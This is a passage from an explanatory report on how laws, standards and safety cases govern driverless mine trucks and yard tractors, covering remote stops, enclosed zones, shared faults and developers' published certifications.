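The wording creates practical problems. The first is that the supervisor must be able to see the area to stop the machine, as well as to start or move it. Taken literally, this means a supervisor whose camera has just failed could not stop the machine. Lawmakers presumably had only starting and moving in mind, and a sensible designer would keep the stop available at all times and make the machine halt by itself when the picture disappears.

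If a broken scanner stops a truck on a ramp, the truck's protective devices are no longer working, so the supervisor may not move it to a lay-by. Somebody must either drive it under the rules for remote drivers or walk up to it. This restriction prevents a blind restart, but a worker may have to approach a truck stopped in a dangerous place.

The third difficulty arises when the link fails. Since the machine must not operate without an active supervisory function, a truck that loses its link apparently has to stop where it is. Driving on slowly to a park-up could be safer, and the Western Australian code leaves that option open after some non-critical faults. A European manufacturer might argue that driving to the park-up is part of stopping safely, but the European text does not clearly support this.

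### When the remote person is the driver

The European Union counts anyone responsible for a machine's movement as its driver, including a person who guides it by remote control. It requires only autonomous machines to detect people or work in an enclosed zone, so a remotely driven machine may depend on its driver to notice pedestrians.

In teleoperation, therefore, the law does let a remote person replace the vehicle's own driving ability. This is a long-established arrangement for machines that an operator steers with a radio control box while standing a few metres away. In return, the driver must be able to see well enough to work in complete safety for everyone exposed to the machine, with extra devices where direct vision is inadequate. The machine must stop automatically in four situations:

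- the driver loses control;
- it receives a stop signal;
- it detects a fault in a safety-related part;
- no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

The last of these is the passive stop described earlier, and the Regulation leaves its time limit open.

The visibility rule is hard to meet for a driver who sees only through cameras. In the Swiss trials, remote train drivers failed to recognise most drag shoes in time. A manufacturer would have to show that its cameras reveal a person lying on the ground from farther away than the stopping distance, or keep the machine slow enough to stop within the distance the cameras cover.

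Some products combine both roles. In Muuga, Fernride's tractors drive themselves, but a remote operator can take full control and steer one past a bird. Because the operator does this to let the tractor continue its job, not just to move it to a safe position, the operator probably becomes a driver at that moment, and the stricter rules on visibility apply.

Where control modes need different protections, the Regulation requires a selector that can be locked in each position, or another method that limits who may use certain functions. The selected mode must override all others except the emergency stop. These requirements would help prevent mistakes like the one in June 2014, when a worker apparently switched an autonomous truck to manual without realizing it.

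Remote assistance is harder to classify. In one method that Majstorovic and colleagues tested, the operator only approved a path that the taxi had planned from a few clicked points. A yard tractor guided this way would still steer and brake by itself, so the operator would hardly be its driver. But approving a route around an obstacle is more than stopping the vehicle, starting it or moving it to a safe position. The classification will matter soon because developers are turning to this kind of command so that each operator can handle more vehicles.

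### An enclosed zone or a sensor

European Union rules give manufacturers of autonomous machines two ways to protect people from the moving machine. The machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, or it can carry devices intended to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The risk assessment determines whether the manufacturer needs one or both. The rules do not list emergency stops or remote supervisors as alternatives to these measures.

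The enclosed zone is a limited form of the substitution claim, because site limits replace the machine's ability to detect people. It suits an automated container stack that nobody enters while the carriers run, but it suits most mines and yards poorly. The Regulation defines a guard as part of the machinery that protects people with a physical barrier, so an ordinary earth bank may not qualify. If part of a protective device is missing or broken, the machine has to stop or be unable to start. A permit does not provide this protection, because a driver who forgets to ask for one can still drive in.

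Suppose a mine tried to meet the rule with gates that stop the trucks when a gate is opened. The nearest truck is travelling at 40 km/h, the signal takes 0.3 seconds to reach it, its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and it then slows at 3 m/s². It stops 4.5 seconds after the gate opens. A person walking in at 1.6 metres a second covers about 7 metres in that time, and a pick-up at 30 km/h covers about 38. The heaviest trucks have slower brakes and take 6.5 seconds to stop, which increases the distances to about 10 and 54 metres. Each gate must be at least that far from the nearest truck lane.

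A mine could make room for this, but it would lose too much production. In the earlier invented example, vehicles and crews entered the autonomous zone 120 times a day. If each entry stopped the trucks for two minutes and no entries overlapped, the trucks would stand still for four hours a day. They would also have to stay stopped while a grader or water cart worked among them. An operator who needs people and machines in the same area at once therefore has to use detection, alone or with barriers.

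The text requires devices "intended to detect" people and obstacles but sets no minimum distance or success rate. The truck that hit the water cart in 2014 had such devices and detected the cart too late. A separate rule requires braking that ensures safety at every load, speed, slope and ground condition the manufacturer allows for. Read together, the two rules require detection far enough ahead for the machine to stop, but the manufacturer has to work out that distance and justify it in the risk assessment.

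Detectors also face closer checks before sale. Devices that detect people must go through specific assessment procedures. Safety systems that use machine learning and change their own behaviour are on a separate list, for products with greater uncertainty or a worse accident record, and an independent body must assess them. A manufacturer probably faces less scrutiny for a plain fence with mechanical locks than for a pedestrian detector that uses machine learning.

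The Regulation also requires manufacturers of autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic to enable the recording of data on the safety software's decisions. The data must remain available for a year. Such logs could show whether a truck was already braking when a remote operator pressed the button, which the accident record does not show. But the Regulation provides for these logs only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when authorities ask. Companies could still analyse similar logs of their own.

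### Where a yard tractor falls

Whether the EU's Machinery Regulation applies to a vehicle depends partly on the vehicle's approval for public roads. The regulation excludes motor vehicles, and the systems designed for them, where they fall within the EU's road vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858. It has a similar exclusion for farm and forestry tractors. According to its preamble, road vehicles not subject to EU approval come under the Machinery Regulation, except for the risks of driving on public roads.

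| Vehicle | Does the Machinery Regulation apply? |
|---|---|
| Haul truck built only for mines | Yes |
| Terminal tractor built only for ports, without EU road approval | Yes |
| Yard tractor with EU road approval | No, apart from machinery mounted on it |
| Farm tractor under the EU's tractor approval law | No, apart from machinery mounted on it |

The terminal tractor is the most awkward case. Regulation 2018/858 lets manufacturers of vehicles designed mainly for ports, quarries and building sites choose whether to apply for road approval. Two tractors could therefore pull the same trailers along the same lane, but the rule requiring a vehicle to detect people or work in an enclosed zone would apply only to the one without road approval. Road approval concerns how a vehicle performs in traffic, so it is a poor guide to whether a driverless tractor will detect a fitter kneeling in a yard.

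An approved tractor can still come under workplace safety law. The Regulation allows member states to protect workers who use machinery, and employers must assess the risks on their own premises. The German accident insurers' guidance applies that approach to driverless vehicles on company premises and calls for the vehicle to detect people. But guidance for employers does not bind manufacturers as a condition of sale does.

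Anyone who substantially modifies a machine must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a machine meets the requirements. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or raises a risk, and the machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough. Fitting a self-driving kit to a manned loader would probably count. A company that builds a driverless machine for its own use also counts as its manufacturer.

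### When the European rules start

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, including in Northern Ireland. Manufacturers may keep selling products they placed on the market under the old directive before then, so older designs will remain in use for years.

In the *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) from CECIMO, which represents the European machine tool industry, industry groups asked for the Regulation's cybersecurity requirements to be delayed until December 2027. They argued that the delay would keep manufacturers from having to comply twice, under the Regulation and then under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and would give small companies time to find experts.

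Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate corruption, and control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger. These requirements matter for remote operation because a stranger who can send a start command could move a truck.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Regulation concerns artificial intelligence and does not change the start date or grant that delay. Under the amendment, the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act will not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under both laws, though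 the effect will depend on the content of the new requirements. One of its examples is a vision system that detects people, so the rules on how far a manufacturer must prove *v* may become more specific in 2028.

The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) describes a further package on digital paperwork and contact details. Negotiators agreed on its text in June 2026.

### The Western Australian test

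Western Australia's 2015 code of practice instead compares an autonomous mine with one where people drive the trucks. According to WorkSafe WA, the controls should make the autonomous mine at least as safe as one could reasonably expect a non-autonomous operation to be, "even in the event of loss of system communications".

The condition about communications matters because a lost link disables both the remote stop and the remote operator. If the network were down 1% of the time and the trucks kept driving, the invented fleet with 3,000 dangerous encounters a year would have about 30 of them with no remote protection. Under the substitution claim, which treats *v* as 1, all 30 would end in collisions. If the trucks' own driving instead failed once in 10,000 encounters, there would be 0.003 collisions a year during outages.

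The mine operator can instead make every truck stop when the link fails. If stopping is safe, the mine could then meet the test without proving how well its trucks drive. Stopping is usually safe on a dry, level road. On a wet ramp, or where a crew is about to board a truck that may restart, the operator would have to show that stopping is at least as safe as having a human driver carry on through a radio failure.

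The comparison with manned mines is also hard to make, because a single mine has too few deaths to compare and its injury rate would mostly reflect the absence of drivers who could be hurt in the trucks. To apply the code's test honestly, a mine would have to compare the risk to people outside the truck separately, for example by counting dangerously close encounters between trucks and light vehicles per million hours.

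WorkSafe WA's code applies the hierarchy of control, which ranks safety measures much as machinery law does. Mines should first avoid the risk, remove its source, or make it less likely or less severe, such as by stopping work in bad weather, giving other staff a separate way in, or reducing speed. The code classes layers of protection and systems that fail to a safe state separately, as contingency controls, which limit the effects of an incident. A fail-safe stop therefore comes after these first measures, as it does in European law.

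The code does not cover remote operations centres or remote-controlled machines, but parts of it may be relevant to remotely driven machines that can also take control autonomously. It therefore gives little guidance on how many trucks a controller may handle or how clear the picture must be, even though companies have been moving controllers to distant centres.

The code also has limited legal force. Most of the safety test is a recommendation, and a company may follow another method that gives an equivalent or higher standard. But courts may use the code as evidence of what the industry knew about a hazard and what was reasonably practicable. Under the code, introducing autonomous machines at an existing mine was a substantial change, and companies had to submit an updated project management plan to the regulator, setting out the system's limits, its layers of protection and its behaviour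 when something fails.

The code's reporting rules could provide better evidence about stops. WorkSafe WA lists a moving machine that fails to stop on command, whether the command comes from the control room or the onboard system, as an incident that mines had to report under the 1994 mining safety act. A machine that fails to start is not reportable. Publishing the number of failed stops and the number of stop commands would let regulators calculate how often stops fail. That rate would not include stops that worked but came too late.

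### International standards for mines and factories

The working group for the Western Australian code held a joint workshop with an ISO committee in September 2014 to make the code consistent with the mining standard that became ISO 17757. That standard's rules on all-stops and portable remote stops, described earlier, specify which stops a mine must have but not how much of the safety case may depend on them. That limit depends on the risk assessment and on whoever reviews it.

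ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as the carriers that move pallets around factories and warehouses. Like the Machinery Regulation, it distinguishes areas where people may be present from enclosed ones. Trucks generally have to detect people in their path, with the main exception being confined zones that people cannot enter while the trucks run. The standard does not treat remotely controlled trucks as driverless trucks, so it offers no way to replace detection with a remote operator.

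A warehouse is easier to divide this way than a mine, because a fence and locked gate around a row of racks can stay in place for ten years. In a mine, the excavators move every few days, and the roads move with them.

### Where the rules leave room

The table sets out what each set of rules allows in place of a vehicle's own ability to detect people.

| Rules | Can an enclosed zone replace detection? | Can a stop or a remote person replace it? | Left open |
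|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, autonomous machines | Yes, with guards or protective devices | No | Remote assistance, number of machines per supervisor |
| European Union, remotely driven machines | The rule does not apply | Yes, a remote driver can | How good the picture must be |
| WorkSafe WA | Possibly, if the mine is as safe as a manned one | Only if the mine stays as safe when the link fails | Control centres, remote-controlled machines |
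| ISO 17757 | Depends on the risk assessment | Depends on the risk assessment | How much weight stops may carry |
| ISO 3691-4 | Yes, in a confined zone | No | Remotely controlled trucks |

Road-approved yard tractors are the largest gap in Europe. In the United States, federal agencies wrote most of their workplace vehicle rules with human drivers in mind. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule on forklifts and similar trucks covers operator training and driving at length. The mine brake rules quoted earlier set stopping distances for self-propelled equipment but do not cover detecting a person in the road. A rule that the Mine Safety and Health Administration issued in December 2023 requires mines to write a safety programme for their surface vehicles and to evaluate new technology, but it does not specify how a driverless truck must protect people.

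Under these rules, an American mine is freer than a European manufacturer to base its safety case on stops and a control room. The mine still has a general duty to keep its workers safe, but an inspector who thinks the arrangement is too weak has no specific rule on detection to cite. Some states have been stricter. California required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm machines while they moved under their own power, and in 2022 its standards board rejected a petition from the tractor maker Monarch to relax the rule. Such a rule bars a driverless machine however well it detects people, so it excludes both the backup claim and the substitution claim.

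China matters most because about two-thirds of the world's autonomous haul trucks are there. Government guidelines issued in 2020 set a goal of driverless haulage in open-pit coal mines by 2025. That goal explains some of the rapid growth, but it does not determine whether a truck must detect people itself or may rely on a fence and a person in a control room.

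## How is a safety case for a closed site built, and when does it stop holding?

Standards and laws limit what a site may rely on, but somebody still has to show why a particular vehicle is safe in a particular place. Safety engineers do this with claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the tractor stops before it reaches a person in its path". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as test results. The argument explains why that evidence is enough. For example, three hundred successful tests with an upright dummy support the claim only if there is good reason to think nobody in the yard will be kneeling.

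The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *System Safety for Autonomous Mining*, a 2021 white paper from a network of mining companies, suppliers and regulators, suggests up to three versions of a safety case. The preliminary version comes after the requirements are listed, and the interim version after the first design and early checks. The operational version comes just before the machines enter service and includes complete evidence that they meet the requirements. An outside assessor who approves an early version has seen plans and analyses, but little evidence from the finished vehicle.

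### A safety case for one yard

In an invented freight yard, four driverless tractors move trailers at up to 15 km/h on level ground, and one remote operator supervises them all. The safety case's top claim has to name the vehicle, the place, the conditions and the acceptable risk. It might read: "Four tractors of this model, with software version 4.2, will hit a person or an occupied vehicle in the north yard no more than once in 50 years on average, in any weather except ice or thick fog." That target, 0.02 collisions a year, is also invented. Six smaller claims support the top claim.

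| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People and manned vehicles get into a tractor's path at most 100 times a year | The gate and walkways keep most people away, and the yard counts the rest | Gate records, logs of protective stops, and fixed-camera footage that shows intrusions the tractors missed |
| 2. The tractor alone fails to stop in time for at most 1 in 100 of them | The tests cover the people, vehicles, light and weather found in this yard | Brake tests at full load on wet ground, and 300 detection tests without a miss |
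| 3. When a tractor misses somebody, the remote stop fails at most 1 time in 100 | The stop circuit is reliable and somebody notices in time | The circuit's failure rate, timed stops and unannounced drills |
| 4. A stopped tractor stays put until it is safe to move | Restarting takes a deliberate action by someone who can see the tractor | Tests that cut and restore the radio link, and spot checks on isolation |
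| 5. Hardly any single fault disables both the tractor's detection and the remote stop | The two share as few parts, data and people as possible | Tests that deliberately cause each shared fault |
| 6. Claims 1 to 5 stay true | Somebody watches each figure and can suspend driverless work | Change records and monthly counts |

The second row requires 300 tests because, if there are no misses in that many, the miss rate is probably below 1 in 100. This follows from the rule used earlier for records without deaths.

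The third claim relies too much on the remote operator. With four tractors, the earlier calculation gave a 14% chance that another tractor needs the operator at the critical moment. The yard would therefore also need people on the ground with portable stop devices, and drills to show that they use them in time.

No single company can vouch for everything in the table. The developer, for example, can test the brakes but does not control the gate. The Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends providing evidence that the people who can meet each condition have accepted it, and notes that separate safety cases for subsystems make ownership clearer. If the developer's safety case relies on the site to keep pedestrians off the tractor lanes, the yard manager has to agree to that condition.

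*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants wanted safety cases to state their assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and to cover fallback modes as well as normal running. The safety case for a tractor in the yard therefore needs separate evidence that the tractor is safe when it has lost its link or is under remote control.

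### Two routes for a robot in a nuclear pond

The second claim, that the vehicle protects people by itself, is usually the hardest for a developer to support. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) compares two ways of supporting such a claim. Its example is a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond where spent nuclear fuel is stored and navigates partly by machine learning. The hazard is that the robot hits the pond's structure or contents.

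The first route bases the safety claim on a separate guard. Whiskers around the robot trip small switches when they touch something, and the switches cut the power to the propellers. The guard is crude, since a cleverer robot could steer around the obstacle, but engineers can test a switch thousands of times and put its failure rate into the safety case. The guard has to be physically separate from the robot's own sensors, controls and motors, work on a different principle and fail independently of them.

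This approach to the safety case hardly relies on the navigation software, but the software still has to avoid most obstacles. If the vehicle kept bumping into things, the whiskers would wear out, and operators might ignore or disable them.

In the second route, the autonomy itself is part of the safety function. An image classifier and a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, both look for obstacles. If either detects one, a rule-based program chooses a response, such as turning away or reversing, so the robot can keep working.

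That requires much more proof, because the developer has to show that the sensors detect the obstacle, that the rules choose a safe action in every situation, that the code follows the rules and that the action comes in time. Verification software can work through the situations that the rules allow. Anderson and Dennis knew of no tool that could also check timing on the actual code, so they suggest a timer that triggers a complete stop if the action is late. They make no safety claim for the image classifier, because they did not think anyone could yet support one for machine learning. Even their second route therefore depends on the conventional sensor.

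They were reasonably certain that developers could use the first route at once. They thought the second was feasible in the medium term, but it still lacked suitable programming languages and tools. The Global Mining Guidelines Group similarly thought that machine-learning software in mines was unlikely to receive much safety credit, so independent conventional software or other controls would have to reduce the risk.

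The second route is harder for two reasons. First, a whisker does the same thing every time, so past tests are a good guide to the next contact. A classifier has to handle a new scene each time, and 300 tests in daylight are a poor guide to how it will classify a fitter in dark overalls under a trailer at night. Second, steering away has many possible consequences, including hitting somebody else, while stopping has a limited set, such as blocking a lane.

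A yard tractor can't use whiskers, because its guard has to prevent contact with a person. The guard has to detect people from a distance, typically with a laser scanner that triggers the brakes when anything enters a set area. With the braking values used earlier, that area has to reach about 6 metres ahead at 15 km/h on dry ground and 9 metres on wet ground. The scanner may stop the tractor for a plastic bag, and a beam at knee height may pass over a person lying down. The faster the vehicle, the farther away the guard has to detect objects and the more it has to ignore harmless ones. At haul-road speeds, it therefore starts to need the same recognition ability that it was supposed to back up.

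The first route is easy to confuse with the substitution claim because neither relies much on the driving software. But the first route uses a guard on the vehicle, which works even if nobody is watching. A yard that replaced that guard with a fence and a remote operator would lose the part that an engineer can test thousands of times.

### What developers have published

Embotech, which develops driverless terminal tractors, describes a design close to the first route. One part of its software uses AI to drive in mixed traffic, and a separate, predictable part guards against the AI's mistakes. EVMagz reports that all safety-critical functions run on the vehicle.

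Outrider also backs up its AI with conventional protections, according to its *Next-generation technology sets a precedent for autonomous yard performance and safety*. The Robot Report's *Outrider designs safety system for autonomous yard trucks* (2025) describes 14 safety mechanisms, including duplicate hazard detection, backup hardware and continuous health checks. They can override the driving software and stop the truck. Outrider said they address more than 200,000 hazards specific to freight yards.

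The hazard count shows that Outrider did a lot of analysis, but not how safe the trucks are, because the count depends on how finely engineers divide the hazards. For example, 50 kinds of obstacle, 20 positions, 10 kinds of weather and 20 manoeuvres make 200,000 combinations. Even a list that long could omit a situation that matters in a particular yard.

The testing body TÜV SÜD made a preliminary assessment of Outrider's approach to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. It looked at the hazard analysis, testing and safety case, and found that the approach matched its own framework for autonomous vehicles. Outrider was still working to show that it had applied the approach properly and that the approach was effective.

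In the trade press, Osborne (2025) made this sound more final, reporting in *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment* that TÜV SÜD had certified the safety system. But Outrider's chief executive, Andrew Smith, told FreightWaves that TÜV SÜD had approved the company's safety process and that the last steps of validation were still to come. The validation results matter more because a sound process can still produce a truck that fails to detect people.

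In October 2026, *Autonomous Orange* reported that the logistics company YMX would run Outrider's system on its electric yard trucks under a five-year agreement (Borrás, 2026). Work in customers' yards was due to start that year. Borrás also calls the arrangement a pilot and gives no validation results.

Fernride's certificate has a similar history. In the first stage, TÜV SÜD reviewed the hazard and risk analyses, the safety concept, the specifications of the safety functions and the plan for validating them. FERNRIDE (2024) announced that the concept had passed and that the review had identified next steps for improving it. In July 2025, HHLA (2025), which runs the Muuga terminal, announced that TÜV SÜD had certified the safety concept and system design, and said the certificate confirmed that the whole vehicle platform met European standards.

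TÜV SÜD's own announcement is narrower. It describes an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept as an intermediate step towards the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules. Driverless test runs at a port were still in preparation, and the full conformity assessment was to follow. The two accounts are compatible if the certificate covers the design but not the finished machine. Estonia's transport authority also approved the driverless operation, but HHLA's announcement does not explain what the authority checked.

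Embotech appears to have gone further than either company. EVMagz reports that Embotech's tractor has passed an EC type-examination, in which an independent body examines a specimen of a machine. The certificate allows the tractor to carry the CE mark for production use on gated sites. The site operator is still responsible for controlling access, and a type-examination cannot establish how often people walk into the tractors' path at a particular port.

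None of these announcements includes the figures that the hypothetical safety case needs, such as how often the vehicle fails to detect a person, how often the remote stop fails, or how often one fault disables both detection and the remote stop. Companies have reason to keep a full safety case private, because it contains trade secrets and could help an attacker. But a site operator buying the vehicles can ask for these figures in the contract, and should also ask which version of the safety case the assessor saw.

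### One fault that disables two protections

The fifth claim in the invented safety case, that detection and the remote stop rarely fail together, matters more than its place in the list suggests. With 100 intrusions a year and one miss in every 100, the tractors miss one person or vehicle a year. If the remote stop then fails independently 1 time in 100, the expected rate is 0.01 collisions a year, or one in 100 years, which is half the target.

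Now let one miss in ten come from a fault that also disables the remote stop. In terms of the collision rate *h* × *v* × *s*, the chance that the remote stop fails after a miss becomes

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*,

where *c* is the share of misses whose cause also disables the stop, and *f* is the chance that the stop fails for its own reasons. With *c* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.01, *s* is 0.109. The yard can then expect about 0.11 collisions a year, or one in nine years, which is more than five times the target.

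Making the stop more reliable hardly helps, because *s* can never be smaller than *c*.

| Version of the yard | Collisions a year |
|---|---|
| Remote stop fails independently | 0.010 |
| One miss in ten also disables the remote stop | 0.109 |
| The same, with a remote stop ten times as reliable | 0.101 |
| The same as the second row, with half the shared faults removed | 0.059 |
| The same as the second row, with half as many intrusions | 0.055 |
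| No remote stop at all | 1.000 |

In the last row, a remote stop still prevents about nine collisions in ten even when some faults are shared, so it is worth having. But spending money on a better stop circuit helps much less than spending it on removing shared faults or reducing intrusions. Better detection also helps less than it seems to. If the tractor fails to detect people because its map is wrong, a sharper camera may not help.

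Some shared faults are easy to foresee.

| Common cause | How it affects detection | How it affects the remote stop | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The tractor loses the positions that other vehicles broadcast | Stop messages and pictures do not arrive | Onboard sensors that need no network, and a stop when the link fails |
| Digital map | The tractor ignores an object because the map shows open road | The operator sees the same wrong map | Detection that does not use the map |
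| Weather | Rain or fog blinds the sensors, and wet ground lengthens the stop | The operator's picture is blurred too | A speed limit that falls before visibility does |
| Shared software | The computer that detects people freezes | The stop message goes to the same computer | A stop receiver wired straight to the brakes |
| Cyberattack | An intruder changes the map or the settings | The intruder blocks or imitates stop messages | Separate access keys and networks |

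A complete network failure may be the least dangerous of these, because the truck detects the lost signal and stops. A partial failure can be worse. If the video freezes but the short messages that keep the link alive still arrive, the truck drives on while the operator looks at an old picture of an empty lane. The system therefore has to check that each picture is current, as well as that the link is working.

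An incomplete map caused this kind of failure at the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, where trucks reversed over earth banks that the map didn't show. A controller looking at the same map would also have had no reason to intervene.

Cyberattacks differ from the other causes because an attacker chooses the moment and can target both protections, so a failure rate based on past faults is of little use. TÜV SÜD examined how someone might tamper with the Fernride tractor's autonomous functions, and it considers the interaction between safety and security decisive for approving such vehicles.

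People's work routines can also make two protections fail together, even if engineers kept them separate. If the same technician cleans the tractor's laser scanner and the operator's cameras, one skipped cleaning round leaves mud on both.

Counting accidents would take too long to show how large *c* is. At one miss a year, the yard would need 30 years without a joint failure to show that *c* is probably below 0.1. Meeting the target by reducing *c* alone would mean bringing it down to about 0.01, which would take about 300 years to show from experience. Developers therefore have to look for shared faults deliberately. They can switch off a radio mast, load a map that is two metres out, spray water on the sensors and freeze the main computer, checking after each whether the tractor still detects a dummy and whether the stop button still works. The British regulators' workshop also called for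 tests that show the AI is independent of the safety systems.

Such tests cover only the faults someone has thought of. Most engineers would not have listed the fault behind the December 2019 near miss, in which deactivating one vehicle released two stopped trucks. A sound safety case therefore allows for unknown faults in *c*, for example by setting *c* to 0.05 even if every test passes.

### Changes that undo a valid case

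A safety case can be right when the yard approves it and wrong a year later, even if nobody made a mistake in it. The sixth claim guards against this by having the yard monitor each figure in the case. At 100 intrusions a year, the yard expects about two a week. Seven in one week would occur by chance only about once in five years, so that would be a reasonable signal to suspend driverless work and find out what has changed.

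Assigning more vehicles to each operator is tempting because the vehicles themselves don't have to change, but it raises the chance that another vehicle needs the operator. That chance was about 10% with three tractors and about 30% with eight. If only the operator could trigger the remote stop, *f* would be at least as high as these figures. At those minimum values, with one miss in ten still disabling the stop, expected collisions would rise from 0.19 to 0.37 a year. Wilpinjong's risk assessment did not address whether four dozers needed more protection than one.

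The people in the control room can change too. In 2025, Fernride's chief executive, Hendrik Kramer, told FreightWaves that the company planned to train its customers' staff as operators and withdraw its own people, leaving a technical hotline. If the safety case relies on reaction times measured with Fernride's employees, somebody has to measure the reaction times of the customers' staff before Fernride withdraws.

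Mixed traffic changes the meaning of the first claim, because once outside lorries may use the yard, a vehicle in the tractor's path is part of the ordinary traffic. Outrider's trucks are meant for yards like this. Thirty lorries a day that each cross a tractor lane twice make 18,000 crossings in 300 working days. If the tractor has to brake for 1 in 20, it has 900 encounters a year instead of 100. If everything else stays as in the second row of the table of collision rates, the expected rate rises to about one collision a year.

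Software updates can change all the vehicles overnight. Fernride's tractors receive them continuously over the air, and the AI learns from unusual situations. A new version may well be better on average, but strictly, the 300 tests without a miss apply only to the old one. An update that improves pedestrian recognition can make bicycle recognition worse.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends testing at each deployment after a significant software change. It also recommends updating the documents, controlling who can make changes, and keeping a procedure for returning to the previous version. A developer could replay recorded encounters through every new version, repeat the track tests for larger changes, and install each version on one tractor first. If all the tractors receive an update on the same night, a fault in it could be a common cause of failure across the fleet.

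A separate guard makes updates easier to approve because changing the driving software does not affect the scanner or its test results. The exception is an update that changes how the vehicle moves. If it raises the speed from 15 to 20 km/h, the dry stopping distance grows from about 6 metres to about 9, and a scanner set to react at 7 metres triggers the brakes too late.

Some updates affect several claims in a safety case at once. In the autumn of 2025, Kodiak, an American developer of driverless trucks, released an update that included AI models for interpreting unusual scenes. Kodiak's *2025*, the company's review of the year, reports that the update as a whole reduced the need for remote human support. This is an improvement, but operators who help less often also get less practice, and their company may give them more trucks to supervise. A reviewer who checks only the new recognition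 software would miss both effects.

Adding a protective measure also counts as a change. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, 2025), which covers robots on construction sites, recommends repeating the risk assessment after each measure, because the measure can create other hazards. A solid fence beside a walkway keeps pedestrians off the tractor lane, but it also hides them from the scanner until they reach a gap in the fence.

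### Does the evidence carry over to a new site?

Developers argue that completing each step justifies the next. Kramer said some of Fernride's engineers would have preferred to put six driverless tractors to work at once, but the company chose to expand in small steps, proving that each one works before taking the next. Outrider has collected data in yards for parcels, retail, rail freight and manufacturing since 2019, and argues that this variety makes each customer's site safer.

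Both arguments have some merit. A fault that appears when there are three tractors endangers fewer people than one that appears when there are thirty. Training a detector on many yards exposes it to more kinds of clothing, trailer and lighting than training it on one.

Kramer's stated reason for taking small steps was to avoid disrupting customers' operations, but a step can satisfy a customer and still prove little about rare accidents. If three tractors run a total of 18,000 hours in a year without a collision, that shows only that the collision rate is probably below one per 6,000 hours. At 6,000 hours per tractor, that still allows one collision per tractor per year. Small steps are better for measuring frequent events, such as intrusions, protective stops and failed restarts, so a developer should decide in advance which of these counts will permit the next step.

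Anderson and Dennis object to moving evidence between sites because an analysis of a robot's behaviour is not enough for a safety case if it leaves out the robot's task and location. The Global Mining Guidelines Group says that nobody can test every environment beforehand, and that obstacle avoidance has to fit the objects found at each site.

A developer could have records of 1,000 intrusions at ten different yards without a single miss. If intrusions at the next yard are similar, the miss rate there is probably below 0.3%. But 5% of intrusions at that yard might involve night-shift workers in dark clothing, a group absent from the earlier records, and the tractor might miss half of them. That group alone would give a miss rate of 2.5%, about eight times the 0.3% limit, even though the earlier records were accurate.

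Some evidence carries over to a new site. An identical tractor with the same load brakes the same way on similar ground, and the reliability of the stop circuit hardly depends on the site. Evidence about the rate of intrusions, the map, the radio coverage, the slopes and the habits of local drivers has to be gathered again. The same is true of trespassers, since a yard with a well-kept fence provides little experience of them. Participants in the British workshop noted that people operating machines can often deal with trespassers better than an autonomous robot can.

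Moving to a different kind of work is a larger change. In December 2025 the drone maker Quantum Systems bought Fernride, whose trucks the German armed forces had already used in initial tests (FERNRIDE, 2025). DroneLife (2025) quotes Kramer as expecting the defence experience to carry over to civilian logistics, and Sraders (2025), writing in Sifted, quotes Quantum Systems promising to keep the port business. Military trials could make the tractors better at handling rough ground or lost links, but they are unlikely to show how often dock workers step out from behind a container. The regulators' workshop identified the general problem of robots taking on tasks outside the limits of their original safety case.

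### A short stretch of public road

*Connected Automated Transport at Yards* (van Kempen, Onverwagt and Santing, 2026) explains that Dutch logistics companies prefer to start automated transport in yards because approval for public roads is hard to obtain. The researchers want to extend their planning method to industrial zones and to transport between logistics hubs.

The first extension may be as short as 200 metres of public road between two yards. A tractor at 15 km/h covers it in 48 seconds. With 20 crossings a day on 300 days a year, the tractors spend only 80 hours a year on the road. But if another road user passes every ten seconds, the tractors meet nearly 29,000 a year, compared with 100 intrusions in the yard. Most of these meetings need no reaction, but the site operator can no longer control who the tractors meet.

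Each of the other claims weakens too. Cars may approach at 50 km/h, so the scanner's range, which was adequate in the yard, may be too short. A tractor that stops in the lane is an obstacle to drivers who don't know the yard's rules. The developer can't give every cyclist a portable stop device. It therefore needs a new safety case for those 80 hours, even though the vehicle is the same.

Public road regulators may ask for a safety case. Trucking Dive reports that California requires a structured one covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operation. Having the vehicle wait for a gap in traffic under a flagger's control, or closing the road for each crossing, would restore some of the yard's conditions, so part of the site's original safety case might still hold.

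Kodiak's trucks deliver sand to oil producers in the Permian Basin, in the American Southwest, with nobody in the cab. The company measures its readiness for this kind of industrial work separately from its readiness for long-haul highways. In late 2025, it put readiness at 100% for industrial work and 78% for highways. These figures are the share of claims and evidence in each safety case that Kodiak considers materially complete, not the probability that the truck is safe.

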